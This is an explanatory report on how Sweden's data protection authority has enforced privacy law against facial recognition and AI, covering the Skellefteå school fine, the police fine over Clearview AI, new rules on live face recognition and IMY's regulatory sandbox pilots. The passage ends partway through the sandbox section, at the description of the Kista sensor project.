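# How Sweden's data protection authority has policed facial recognition and AI

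## The authority, the law and the first fine: face recognition in a Skellefteå school

The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten, IMY) enforces data protection law in Sweden. It opened on 1 July 1973 as the world's first data protection authority, according to its 2020 annual report, *Årsredovisning 2020*. It was called Datainspektionen until 1 January 2021. IMY's *Our mission* lists its tasks, which range from guidance for organisations to audits that can lead to fines. Its remit is to protect privacy without needlessly obstructing new technology, according to the Government Offices of Sweden's *Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection*.

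The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers most processing of personal data. Processing means almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person. When the police and similar authorities process data for law enforcement, the Swedish Criminal Data Act (Brottsdatalagen 2018:1177) applies instead. IMY fined the Swedish Police under that act in 2021, and the administrative court upheld the fine (Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm, 2021). Under the GDPR, the controller is the body that decides why and how to process personal data, and it is responsible for the processing. A processor handles the data for the controller, on its instructions. The controller needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as consent or a task in the public interest.

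Face recognition software turns pictures of a known person into a facial template. The template is a mathematical representation of the person's features, according to *Case study* by the ICO, the British data protection regulator. When a camera captures a new face, the software compares it with the stored templates to find a match. The GDPR calls such information biometric data. When an organisation uses it to identify someone, the GDPR treats it as sensitive data, and Article 9 forbids processing it unless an exception applies. One reason for the strictness is that people can change a password or a card but not a face, as Peter Birgersson of the consultancy Deloitte pointed out in Computer Weekly's *Sweden’s first GDPR fine sets regulatory tone*.

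IMY imposes administrative fines without going to court first. Swedish law caps fines on public bodies at SEK 5 million for breaches of duties such as risk assessment and at SEK 10 million for breaches of the basic principles or of Article 9. A fined body has three weeks to appeal to the Administrative Court in Stockholm. Further appeals can go to the Administrative Court of Appeal and then to the Supreme Administrative Court.

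### The trial at Anderstorp

On 14 January 2019 the public broadcaster SVT reported that Anderstorp upper secondary school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, had tested a camera that registered which pupils came to class. IMY opened a case five weeks later. Its letter, Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn* (2019), put 16 questions to the municipality's upper secondary school board, a body of local politicians. The board replied that it was the controller, so any fine would fall on the board, not the school.

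IMY, then called Datainspektionen, described the trial in its decision of 20 August 2019, *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (case DI-2019-2221). For three weeks a camera filmed 22 pupils as they walked into a classroom, and the system compared the pictures with face images the school had registered beforehand. The school kept the face images, with first names and surnames, on a local computer with no internet connection, in a locked cabinet. Guardians gave explicit consent, and pupils could decline to take part.

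The supplier was Tieto, a Finnish IT company. Vale's *A Lesson On Facial Recognition, Privacy, And GDPR From The Far North*, a blog post for the consultancy Forrester, reports that Tieto also tried radio tags that registered pupils within range of a receiver. Many pupils forgot their tags, which left gaps in the register, and face recognition worked better.

The board wanted to save time. It said that taking attendance by hand took 10 minutes per lesson and that face recognition would save 17,280 hours a year at the school. At 10 minutes per lesson, that is 103,680 lessons a year, or 576 a day over a 180-day school year. This calculation is also based on the camera eliminating all of the teachers' attendance work, and Vale gives the same 17,280 hours as the total time they spent on it. IMY repeated the board's figure in its account of the facts without testing it, and its legal reasoning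 did not depend on the figure being right.

### Consent between unequal parties

The board had run the project as a trial. IMY said that the GDPR has no exemption for trials, so a test on 22 pupils must meet the same requirements as a permanent system.

The board's main defence was consent. It had told guardians the project's purpose and what data it would involve, and had asked for their explicit and voluntary approval. Teachers took attendance in the usual way for pupils who stayed out of the trial, and pupils who joined could withdraw at any time. IMY did not dispute that this choice existed.

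IMY's objection concerned the relationship between the school and its pupils. The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous expression of a person's wishes. Recital 43, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, adds that consent should not serve as a legal basis where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller, especially if the controller is a public authority. IMY concluded that it had to consider this relationship as well as the options pupils were offered. Many pupils are children, and they depend on their school for grades and student aid, which affect their later studies and work.

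This does not rule out consent in schools altogether. IMY cited a 2017 Swedish government inquiry, which found that schools could rely on consent in some cases, such as photographing pupils for a school catalogue. IMY reasoned that attendance is different because public law requires the school to check it and the record matters a good deal to the pupil. Later in the decision, IMY states more broadly that consent cannot count as voluntary within school activities at all. Taken literally, that would exclude the catalogue photographs too. The narrower version is probably more reliable, since it is the one IMY gave reasons for.

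IMY's argument is stricter than the lesson Vale drew from it, which was that written consent is not enough if someone has pressured or coerced the person into giving it. Vale recommended "meaningful consent" instead, but IMY did not find that anybody had pressured a pupil. Its reasoning would apply equally to a family that was enthusiastic about the camera, so a better form or a friendlier explanation would not have helped the board.

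### Public interest and sensitive data

The board also pointed to its public duties. The Administrative Procedure Act requires efficient handling of cases, the Education Act requires schools to act on absence, and upper secondary schools must report truancy to the agency that pays student aid. IMY accepted part of this argument. Under the Education Act, a pupil must attend unless there is a valid reason not to, and the head teacher must normally ensure that guardians are told of an unexcused absence the same day. A school needs a register to do this, so the usual processing of attendance data is necessary for a task in the public interest.

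IMY found a legal basis for taking attendance, but no explicit support for using sensitive data to do it. According to the preparatory works to the Swedish Data Protection Act, which supplements the GDPR, the law behind a public task must be more precise and foreseeable the more serious the intrusion. The Swedish constitution requires specific statutory support for a significant intrusion that amounts to surveillance of someone's personal circumstances. IMY nevertheless did not list Article 6 among the provisions that the board had breached, and based its finding of illegality on Article 9.

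Under that article the board needed an exception from the ban on processing sensitive data. Explicit consent is one, and it failed for the reason already given. The other candidate was the exception for important public interests, which only works together with national law. IMY therefore went through the Data Protection Act, which lets public authorities process sensitive data in certain situations:

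- An authority may do so when someone has submitted the data to it and the law requires the processing. This provision is about matters such as registering documents and receiving e-mail, and IMY found it irrelevant.
- An authority may do so when it is necessary for handling a case. A case in Swedish administrative law ends with a decision that affects somebody. Taking attendance leads to no such decision and is simply something the school does, so the provision did not apply.
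- In other situations an authority may do so if an important public interest makes it necessary and the intrusion on privacy is not undue. The preparatory works warn against routine use of this provision in day-to-day operations, and few things in a school are more routine than attendance. IMY also considered the intrusion undue, given that the board had filmed dependent children in their everyday environment.

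The same section of the act also prohibits searches that aim to produce a selection of people based on sensitive data. IMY held that face recognition breached this prohibition too, because it has to search stored faces to identify a pupil. If this far-reaching interpretation is correct, a public authority that relies on these provisions can hardly use face recognition to identify anyone, however good its reasons. The board would have lost even without this finding.

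### Proportionality and the missing assessment

Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, and recital 39 says that an organisation should process such data only if it cannot reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. The board argued that face recognition met this test. It said that it needed to know for certain who was present, that checks had shown errors in the manual registers, and that face recognition met the demands of the law and the project better than the other methods it had tried.

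IMY replied that the trial was a serious intrusion even though it was short and involved few pupils, and that schools can check attendance in less intrusive ways. It did not say which ways or respond to the claim about errors, and this is the least developed part of the decision. Birgersson suggested passwords or cards, but pupils could leave cards at home, as they had the tags. The better answer is that the board itself kept using ordinary registration for pupils who declined to take part. An imperfect register may well be good enough when the alternative is to collect biometric data from children.

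A controller must also write an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to involve a high risk. Article 35 requires the controller to describe the processing in the assessment, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, examine the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out measures against those risks. If a high risk remains, Article 36 requires the controller to consult IMY before the processing begins (prior consultation).

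The board did have a risk assessment, but in it the board assumed that the processing was legal, which an assessment should have examined. The board acknowledged that the data were biometric and sensitive. It then stated that guardians had consented, the law supported the processing, the equipment had no network connection, only authorised staff had access and the school would delete the data after the test. It therefore concluded that it needed no special risk assessment for the sensitive data and that approval in its register of processing activities was enough.

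An appendix on the "classroom of the future" listed some drawbacks of the technology. The system needed quite a few pictures of each person, the camera needed a clear view of everyone, and a headscarf could make identification fail. The appendix treated the headscarf as a technical problem. A system that works less well for pupils who wear one surely also raises a question about their rights, although IMY did not make that point.

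IMY found that the trial called for an impact assessment because it combined systematic camera surveillance, sensitive data, children in a position of dependence and a new technology. The board's document did not analyse the risks to the pupils' rights or discuss proportionality, which breached Article 35. Since the board could not show that it had reduced the high risk, it also breached Article 36 by not consulting IMY before the trial.

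The Camera Surveillance Act, as it stood in 2019, required public authorities to get a permit before they monitored a place open to the public. A classroom is not such a place, so the board needed no permit. IMY pointed out that this did not make the surveillance lawful.

### The fine and the warning

IMY set the fine at SEK 200,000, about EUR 20,000. Because all the breaches concerned the same processing, the higher cap of SEK 10 million applied to the total fine, which came to 2% of that cap. IMY rejected a reprimand, which the GDPR allows for minor infringements, because the trial had involved sensitive data about dependent children.

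When IMY set the amount of the fine, it counted the same facts as aggravating, along with the number of articles the board had breached. It also treated the processing as intentional because the board had carried it out to make its work more efficient. This proves that the board meant to use the camera but hardly that it meant to break the law, and its risk assessment suggests that it believed the trial was lawful. IMY counted it as mitigating that the trial had lasted three weeks and involved 22 pupils. It also took into account that it had learned of the trial from the media.

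Opinions differed on whether the fine was high. A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued that it was, and calculated that 2% of the EUR 20 million maximum for private organisations would be at least SEK 4.3 million. That comparison is weak, because IMY made an overall assessment and did not start from a percentage. The commentary notes more convincingly that IMY did not examine the security of the data or the information given to pupils, and that breaches there could have raised the fine. The fine looks small beside later ones. In November 2020 IMY fined Stockholm's Board of Education SEK 4 million, twenty times as much, over security failings in a school IT system, according to IMY's *Serious deficiencies in the Stockholm online School Platform* (2020). As of July 2026, the Skellefteå fine was the 38th largest of the 46 Swedish fines in the database behind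 GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *School in Skellefteå*.

The fine covered what the board had already done. IMY also issued a warning, which is a formal notice that planned processing is likely to infringe the GDPR. The board had told IMY that it intended to keep using face recognition for attendance, and IMY warned that this would probably breach Articles 5 and 9 again. The warning did not ban the plan, but after receiving it the board could not have claimed that the law was unclear.

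### Reactions and the appeal

The board appealed, with support from the Swedish Association of Local Authorities and Regions. The association argued that public bodies must be able to test digital technologies to understand them and find their limits, and that a school that does so should not face a fine. Computer Weekly reported fears that the fine would make organisations more cautious about digital technology.

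The lawyers and consultants who commented mostly took IMY's side. Sofia Edvardsen of the law firm Sharp Cookie Advisors thought the reasoning was correct, although she had not expected IMY to be so strict about what a risk assessment must contain. Birgersson thought the ruling would help organisations see which safeguards they need, and did not accept that it would hold back digital development. Lena Lindgren Schelin, then IMY's director general, said that face recognition was in its infancy but developing fast, and that there was a great need for clarity about the rules, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Swedish data protection authority issues first fine for biometrics use under GDPR*.

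Melander (2019) had more sympathy for the board in *Sanktionsavgift för skola som använde ansiktsigenkänning*. He wrote that the fine might seem very severe, since the law is complex and the board had made what he considered a thorough assessment before the trial. But he found the decision exceptionally well reasoned and thought an appeal unlikely to succeed. He thought the board could have avoided the fine by asking for prior consultation.

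That last point is the best reply to the association, because the board could have consulted IMY about the limits of the law before the trial began. If no exception in Article 9 covers face recognition for attendance, however, IMY would have had to advise against the trial, and the board would have avoided the fine only by not running it. The association's complaint therefore has some force as a criticism of the law, which makes no allowance for experiments, but less as a criticism of IMY for applying it. IMY has since begun to offer in-depth guidance to selected projects before they start.

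Melander's prediction proved correct. On 24 June 2021 IMY announced that the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm had rejected the appeal, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021). The court ruled that the consent could not count as voluntary and so could not serve as a legal basis. MLex reported no other ground, so it is unclear how the court viewed IMY's more debatable points, such as the prohibition on searches. The board could still have appealed to the Supreme Administrative Court, but no further appeal is known.

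## The fine on the Swedish Police for using Clearview AI

In the autumn of 2019, soon after IMY fined the school board in Skellefteå, a few Swedish police employees began using Clearview AI, a face recognition app from an American company of the same name. The company copies pictures of faces from websites and social media. It turns the faces into templates and stores them in a database that its clients can search, according to *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, a commentary from the London barristers' chambers 11KBW.

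A user uploads a picture of someone, and the app compares the face with those in the database and returns the web addresses of possible matches. Those pages may well reveal the person's name. The company said it had three billion pictures from Facebook, YouTube and millions of other sites, according to IMY's decision in the police case, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt brottsdatalagen* (2021). The Record's *UK privacy authority to appeal decision overturning $10 million fine* later put the figure at 30 billion.

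Britain's ICO fined Clearview itself £7.5 million in May 2022 for scraping pictures of UK residents, but a tribunal sided with the company. The Upper Tribunal ruled on the regulator's appeal in October 2025 and then gave Clearview permission to take the case to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). IMY's case concerned a user of the app, so IMY did not have to decide whether Clearview had built its database lawfully.

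### Who used the app

IMY opened its case in February 2020, after media reports that Swedish law enforcement might have used Clearview. The police told IMY that some employees had used the app several times between autumn 2019 and 3 March 2020, although the police authority had not supplied it.

Six of these employees worked at the National Operations Department, and five of them used the app in operational work. Among other things, they tried to identify child victims of suspected sexual offences and unknown people in surveillance of serious organised crime. Staff in Region South used it to investigate sexual offences against children and tested it on pictures from an internal portal for sharing intelligence. After the media reports, the police's data protection officer recommended that the National Forensic Centre and the National Operations Department tell staff that such use was not allowed.

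These purposes were far more important than taking attendance in a school. IMY did not question them, but it objected to how the police had pursued them.

### Why the police answered for an app they had not approved

IMY decided the case on 10 February 2021 (DI-2020-2719). Under the Criminal Data Act, the police authority is the controller for all processing under its direction or on its behalf, including processing by employees and hired staff. Police employees had used Clearview to do their jobs, with data from current investigations. In most cases a criminal investigation was under way, so they were exercising public authority. IMY concluded that the police were responsible even though they had neither provided nor approved the app.

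This seems right. Otherwise a police force could avoid responsibility by knowing less about what its staff do.

### Three breaches of the Criminal Data Act

A controller must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that its processing is lawful, and must be able to show that it is. The police sent IMY one internal routine on personal data, but nothing on how they trained staff or made sure that the routine reached employees. Employees in two separate parts of the organisation had used Clearview, which IMY took as a sign that the routine had not been effective enough. It found a breach of chapter 3, section 2.

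The breach of chapter 2, section 12 concerned facial biometric data. The police may process biometric data only if a specific rule allows it and the processing is absolutely necessary for its purpose. A separate act on police data contains such a rule, so the police, unlike the school board, had no problem finding support in law. But they also had to show absolute necessity, which they had not assessed before using the app. They could not tell IMY whether Clearview stored the uploaded faces, how it matched them, or whether it passed them on to others or to countries outside the EU.

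Clearview matches people's biometric data against huge amounts of personal data that it has collected from the open internet without any filtering. IMY also thought that law enforcement's use of such a service could probably not meet the strict necessity requirement in the act and the EU directive behind it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, had expressed a similar opinion. IMY did not need to rely on this view to find a breach, because the police had not shown why their searches were absolutely necessary.

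The third breach was the lack of an impact assessment, which chapter 3, section 7 requires much as the GDPR does. IMY considered the requirement clearly relevant to facial recognition that used new technology from an external company based outside the EU. It blamed the omission on the same organisational weaknesses, as employees had started using the app without considering the legal position or the risks.

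### The fine and the orders

IMY fined the police SEK 2.5 million (about EUR 250,000), a quarter of the SEK 10 million maximum. The maximum was the same in the school case, but the police's fine was 12.5 times the school board's.

IMY could not establish whether anyone had suffered actual harm, but under the preparatory works to the act, a risk of harm is enough. IMY considered the risk high because the pictures were sensitive and nobody could say what had happened to them after staff uploaded them. Many were probably confidential, and the police gave no legal ground for disclosing them to an outside company. Poor routines or ignorance of the rules could not reduce the fine. IMY took into account in the police's favour that they had shared data about only a few people, but counted against them that the use had gone on for some months and had stopped only after IMY began to investigate.

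IMY added that the app had given staff access to sensitive data about a large number of people, and cited EU court rulings on authorities' access to data in bulk. That claim is debatable, since a user sees only the web addresses of possible matches. It is not known what happened to the uploaded pictures, which is a better reason for a substantial fine.

IMY also issued three orders, all with a deadline of 15 September 2021:

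- The police had to train staff and take other organisational measures so that their routines reached the whole organisation.
- They had to inform the people whose data staff had uploaded, unless confidentiality prevented it, for example to protect an investigation.
- They had to take possible and relevant measures to have the data deleted from Clearview.

The last order required the police only to try to have the data deleted, presumably because they had no control over what Clearview, an American company, stored. The police appealed only against the fine, so the orders stood. Two weeks after the deadline, the administrative court noted that it was still unclear what had happened to the data, and it is not known whether Clearview ever deleted them.

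### The appeal

The police asked the Administrative Court in Stockholm (Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm) to cancel or reduce the fine. The court rejected the appeal on 30 September 2021 (case 4756-21).

The police complained that IMY had never asked about their guidelines and training. The court replied that IMY had told the police on 14 December 2020 that it was considering a breach on this point, and had given them until 11 January 2021 to send more documents. The court thought this was reasonable.

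The police now sent the court the documents that IMY had not seen. Staff took a compulsory course in information security, and the guidelines allowed them to use only employer-issued phones and tablets at work. The police argued that a few of about 33,000 employees had broken the rules, and that the law cannot require every employee to get everything right every time. Staff had also stopped using Clearview AI as soon as the data protection officer's recommendation was circulated, which in the police's view proved that they could reach their employees.

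Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm accepted that the police had taken measures, but said it must also consider whether these were suitable and effective. The guidelines contained nothing specific about biometric data or face recognition, and their guidance on photographs referred to two laws that parliament had since repealed. The police had given no clear instructions on face recognition, so they could hardly blame a few individuals for ignoring them, which largely answers the argument about the 33,000 employees.

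The police were revising their training to say explicitly that staff must not use external apps without a prior assessment. The court also held this against them, inferring that the earlier training had been inadequate. This argument is harsher because it treats an organisation's correction of a mistake as evidence against it.

The police admitted that nobody had examined beforehand whether the searches were necessary. They argued that a biometric comparison can be absolutely necessary to investigate sexual abuse of children or to identify people linked to serious organised crime. This is plausible at least for abused children, because they are unlikely to be in a police register and an internet search may be the only way to identify them. But the police made the argument in general terms and did not show that it applied to the searches their staff had carried out.

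The court said it could not conclude that the searches had been absolutely necessary, because there was no prior legal assessment and so little information about how the app had handled the data. It saw no reason to depart from IMY's assessment, but it did not discuss IMY's wider view of services like Clearview. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a police force could have used the app lawfully if it had documented its need and known what the company did with the pictures.

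The police also argued that they could not be blamed for the missing impact assessment, since employees had tried out a free app without telling their managers. The court answered that neither the act nor its preparatory works allow an exception for this.

The police contested the fine itself by citing preparatory works that call it unreasonable to fine an authority because someone has mishandled personal data in an isolated case. They added that staff had cropped the pictures so that outsiders could not see the context. The court accepted some mitigating circumstances, such as the lack of intent, but gave more weight to the seriousness of the breaches and the danger they had caused. It did not respond to the cropping argument, which is weak because a cropped picture still shows the face that Clearview needs for its search.

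The police could have appealed further, but no ruling by a higher court is known.

### Police registers and scraped databases

The police could still use face recognition after the decision. They may compare biometric data with registers when the law allows it, and the government has worked to expand what the law allows. Biometric Update's *Swedish police want to fight crime with live facial recognition* describes a bill that would create new biometric registers and let the police search the Migration Agency's fingerprints and face photographs from 1 July 2025. The bill's rules on tracing suspects through relatives' DNA did take effect on that date, which suggests that parliament passed it on schedule.

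When the police wanted to use biometric data from the passport register, IMY opposed the proposals, calling them "very far-reaching" and warning of significant privacy risks, according to Biometric Update's *Swedish privacy watchdog opposes police proposal to use passport biometrics*.

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases like Clearview's through untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage. The wording is about building a database, so it is less clear that it covers a police officer who only searches one. That officer would still have to show absolute necessity under the Criminal Data Act.

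### Live face recognition

Live face recognition compares the faces that pass a camera with the face of someone the police are looking for. Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act prohibits the police from using it in public places, but member states may make exceptions by law. Sweden did so with an act that applies from 1 July 2026. According to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, the police may use the technology if it is absolutely necessary to locate or identify a specific person in one of these situations:

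- The police suspect that the person is a victim of kidnapping, trafficking or exploitation, or is missing and a victim of crime.
- There is an imminent risk that the person will commit a serious crime that endangers someone's life or physical safety.
- There are reasonable grounds to suspect the person of a serious crime that can lead to at least four years in prison.
- A court has sentenced the person for such a crime, and the police want to enforce the sentence.

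*Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, published by the parliamentary Justice Committee (Justitieutskottet) in May 2026, sets out the government's reading of "absolutely necessary". Under this reading, the police may not use real-time facial recognition routinely. They should normally have tried other ways of finding the person first, unless these would be futile or take an unreasonable amount of work. Neither IMY nor the court had explained the phrase in such detail in the Clearview case.

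A court decides on permits to investigate or prosecute crimes, and a prosecutor decides on the rest. A permit lasts at most one month. In urgent cases the police can start without one, but they must apply within 24 hours.

The police had welcomed the first draft because it would let them use live identification as fully as the AI Act allows, as they wrote in Polismyndigheten's *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*. IMY could not support it. In June 2025, in IMY's *Yttrande över Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, it argued that the draft set the requirements too low and partly went beyond what the AI Act permits. The government then changed several of the points IMY had criticised:

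| | Draft (2025) | IMY's position | Adopted bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion needed to investigate a crime | The person may be suspected | A higher degree of suspicion | Reasonable grounds for suspicion |
| Use to prevent a crime | A tangible risk | A concrete and imminent threat | An imminent risk to life or physical safety |
| Period and area of a permit | Necessary | Strictly necessary | Absolutely necessary |
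| Biometric method, such as face, voice or gait | No requirement to specify it | The permit should specify it | Not among the required contents of a permit |
| Duration of the law | No time limit | A time limit, with an evaluation before the law becomes permanent | No time limit, but a review after about three years |

The required degree of suspicion may still be too low. IMY cited European Commission guidelines that define a suspect as someone whom there are strong reasons to believe guilty, with sufficient evidence of involvement. In Swedish law, reasonable grounds require concrete circumstances of a certain strength that point to the suspect, which sounds like a lower standard. The Green Party wanted probable cause as the main rule, but the parliamentary Committee on Justice (Justitieutskottet) rejected this.

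IMY also asked for an exemption from the Criminal Data Act's ban on searches that produce a selection of people based on sensitive data. In the school case, it had held that face recognition breaches a similar ban. The government once said that face recognition software does not make such searches, but it has since said that a biometric comparison does if its purpose is to list people who may have left a trace. The later statement gives some support to IMY's far-reaching interpretation in the school case.

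According to Gräsberg (2026), in *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, the Swedish Bar Association objected to letting prosecutors grant permits for live face recognition. It also objected to the lack of public counsel, lawyers who look after individuals' privacy when courts consider secret surveillance. The government answered that live face recognition collects no new information and only processes camera footage that the police already have. It therefore considered the intrusion smaller than with secret surveillance, and the parliament's justice committee (Justitieutskottet) agreed.

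With facial recognition, the police can identify a particular person in what ordinary footage would show as a crowd of strangers, but the technology has to process everyone else's face to do so. The person identified has no part in the permit process. The police must inform that person afterwards if they used the technology to investigate or prosecute a crime, but not if they used it in intelligence work.

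The government also argued that AI can be completely objective, and so reduce the risk of discrimination, if the police use well-designed systems correctly. The Skellefteå board observed that a headscarf could make identification fail, which is a reason for some caution about this argument.

The government intended to make IMY the market surveillance authority for these systems, responsible for checking that they comply with the AI Act. It also intended to require the police to report every use to IMY. In August 2026 Gräsberg reported that the police in southern Sweden, whose staff had used Clearview, planned to start live face recognition in Malmö that autumn. A police manager there hoped to catch more contract killers. It is unclear whether they have started.

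### Searches in recorded pictures

Staff who used Clearview uploaded pictures they already had, so an act on live cameras would not have covered their searches. The AI Act has separate rules for identification after the fact. The Parliamentary Ombudsman (JO) pointed out in *Yttrande över promemorian Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering* that Article 26(10) requires a permit for some uses and limits each use to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific crime.

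Regeringskansliet's *Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering i efterhand* (2025) sets out the government's proposal for Swedish rules on these permits, to apply from 1 January 2027. A prosecutor would decide whether to grant a permit, which would have to state the person, the suspected crime and the material to search. The police supported the proposal in Polismyndigheten's *Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering i efterhand*, writing that they already use the technology and that it makes investigations much more efficient.

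The proposed permits concern targeted searches for people suspected or convicted of a crime. They would not obviously cover a search for an unidentified child victim, which was one of the uses of Clearview. The legality of such a search would still depend on whether it met the Criminal Data Act's requirement of absolute necessity.

IMY raised fewer objections in its *Yttrande över Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering* (2026) than it had to live recognition. It accepted the role of market surveillance authority but said that its new tasks under the AI Act required more money. It also wanted the government to examine whether the police have legal support for everything else they do with personal data before and after they use the technology to search for convicted people. IMY now advises the police as well as auditing them. In 2025 the two authorities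 began to work closely together on data-driven crime fighting that respects privacy, according to IMY's *Årsredovisning 2025*, and IMY has made crime prevention one of its priorities for 2026.

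## The regulatory sandbox and its first three projects

IMY also advises organisations before they do anything it could fine them for. In 2021 and 2022 it had a government assignment to guide innovators on data protection, and many of them wanted to discuss real cases. The data protection authorities in Britain, Norway and France already offered this through regulatory sandboxes. IMY opened Sweden's first national sandbox in 2022, according to *FI:s syn på regulatoriska sandlådor*, a paper by the Swedish financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen.

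### How the sandbox works

By a regulatory sandbox, IMY means in-depth guidance on how data protection law applies to a particular project. IMY listed four conditions for taking part in IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), the final report on its first pilot:

- The organisation has not yet started the processing it wants advice on.
- The project has come far enough to raise fairly concrete legal questions.
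- The participants have time for a series of workshops.
- They accept that IMY will publish a report.

IMY and the participants then choose a few legal questions together. IMY gives guidance orally in workshops over some months, and some sessions go through the technology in detail. Afterwards, it publishes its reasoning so that others can use it. In the first pilot, introductory meetings began in June 2022, the workshops ran from September to December, and the report came out in March 2023. About 15 people took part.

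The sandbox does not exempt participants from the law, although IMY has met organisations that thought it did. It does not give binding approval either. In *Trygghetsmätning i offentliga miljöer med hjälp av IoT-teknik*, its report on the second pilot, IMY wrote that it can only offer guidance and may doubt whether a project is legally possible at all. Its counterparts abroad have made clear that they do not intend to use their corrective powers while giving such guidance. IMY reported this without promising the same, but participants risk little as long as they have not started processing personal data. Taking part in the sandbox is voluntary, unlike prior consultation.

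### Two hospitals and one model

In the first pilot, the regional health care provider Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg wanted to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported them. One provider may have too few patients to train a good model, but secrecy rules make it hard to pool patient records. They therefore planned to use federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model without sharing their raw data. They tested the technique without real personal data, so IMY assessed a planned system rather than one in use.

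The providers first agree on the design of the model and on what it should know about each patient, such as sex, age and length of stay. The model contains weights, numbers that determine how much each piece of information affects the prediction. These are random at first. Each training round then has four steps:

1. Each provider trains its own copy of the model on its own patients, adjusting the weights so that the predictions fit better with what happened to them.
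2. Each provider sends its new weights, but no patient records, to a central server.
3. The server combines the weights into a global model.
4. The server sends the global weights back, and the providers start the next round from them.

They repeat this for an agreed number of rounds. The finished model estimates each patient's probability of readmission as a number between 0 and 1.

Here is an invented example with a single weight. Hospital A has 300 patients and hospital B has 100, and both start with a weight of 0.10 for length of stay. After training, A has 0.20 and B has 0.40. The server averages the two in proportion to patient numbers: (300 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.40) / 400 = 0.25. Both hospitals start the next round from 0.25, which is closer to A's result because A has more patients. (IMY did not say which formula the real project used, but this one is common.)

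With only two hospitals taking part, Hospital B can calculate that A sent 0.20 if it knows the patient numbers, because it already knows its own weight and the average. The average would hide each hospital's contribution better if many took part.

### What IMY told the hospitals

IMY first considered whether each provider could train the model on its own patients' data. It regarded this as a task in the public interest, and Article 9 of the GDPR has an exception for health care if staff have a duty of confidentiality. Both the public interest basis and the exception require support in national law. The Swedish Patient Data Act lets providers process data to develop and secure the quality of their work, so IMY had to decide whether building an AI tool fits that purpose.

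The preparatory works to the health care legislation, written in the mid-1990s, describe quality work mainly as keeping track of incidents and deviations. IMY thought this description reflected the time when it was written. It preferred a "dynamic and technology-neutral" interpretation, under which the meaning of quality work can change as technology develops. The National Board of Health and Welfare, which IMY consulted, supported this interpretation. IMY concluded that there appeared to be a legal basis for the local training.

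This is more generous than IMY's reasoning in the school case, where a general duty to check attendance did not justify using sensitive data. The difference is reasonable because the Patient Data Act specifically covers this kind of data and contains safeguards. But the law must also be foreseeable, and a heart patient can hardly foresee the effect of a provision whose meaning changes with technology. IMY said only that the safeguards and the strong public interest may indicate that the law meets this requirement.

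The next question was whether the providers would disclose patient data to each other by sharing weights. Avoiding this was a main reason for choosing federated learning. However, a model can "remember" parts of its training data, and IMY described two ways in which one provider could exploit this:

- In a membership inference attack, the attacker feeds the global model both its own patients, who were in the training data, and invented ones, who were not. It then trains another model to tell the two groups apart by the predictions they get. This second model can estimate whether, say, a 67-year-old woman with blood group AB was in the training data and so has heart failure. If she is not among the attacker's own patients, she probably belongs to the other provider.
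- In a model inversion attack, the attacker starts with a random patient profile and changes it little by little until the global model's prediction approaches 1. IMY wrote that such a profile was probably in the training data. This seems too simple, because a prediction near 1 only means that the model expects a readmission, and an invented patient could score just as high.

The providers estimated that an attack might succeed given specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work. IMY concluded that it could not rule out the providers gaining access to each other's patient data, and that sharing the weights could therefore count as disclosure. It added that this need not be true of all federated learning. IMY gave no measured success rate for either attack, so its conclusion rests more on whether an attack could succeed than on how likely it is to.

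A disclosure needs its own legal basis. Swedish authorities must give each other information on request unless it is secret, and patient data are generally secret. The providers would therefore need a provision that overrides secrecy. IMY did not examine whether one applied, although this was the most important question for the project.

IMY assumed that each provider was the controller for its own training. It did not assess who would be the controller for the central server, which combines the two sets of weights. It listed possible safeguards, such as simpler models, less training, defences against attacks, and differential privacy (adding noise to data to make individuals harder to identify), but did not examine them. The participants told IMY that the guidance was valuable even though it gave no final answers.

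AI Sweden's LeakPro project addresses the measurement that the pilot lacked. Forsgren and Brännvall (2026), in *LeakPro*, present it as a reproducible way to assess how much a model leaks about its training data. They work at RISE, a Swedish research institute that takes part in the project. They write that whether someone is identifiable depends on who receives the data and what means that recipient realistically has. By that standard, two weeks of specialist work may well be realistic for a large hospital, though it is less clear why a hospital would do it. They also refer to an IMY sandbox on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones. Such data are not automatically anonymous and need leakage testing too.

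### Counting women, men and children in Kista

Several projects met the conditions for the second pilot, in 2023. IMY chose one on connected sensors, partly because it wanted to learn more about a technology that was spreading fast. Stockholm's Traffic Office wanted to know how many women, men and children used Jan Stenbecks torg, a square in the suburb of Kista. Surveys show that women avoid places where they feel unsafe, so the office hoped to use the proportions as a measure of how safe the square felt. It had previously counted people by hand, which was expensive. The other participants were the innovation programme IoT Sverige and Kista Science City, a non-profit company.

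The plan was to use one to three LiDAR sensors, which send out laser pulses and time their return to produce a moving three-dimensional cloud of points. An AI algorithm in or near the sensor would classify each person, and only the totals would go to the Traffic Office. No such algorithm was on the market yet.

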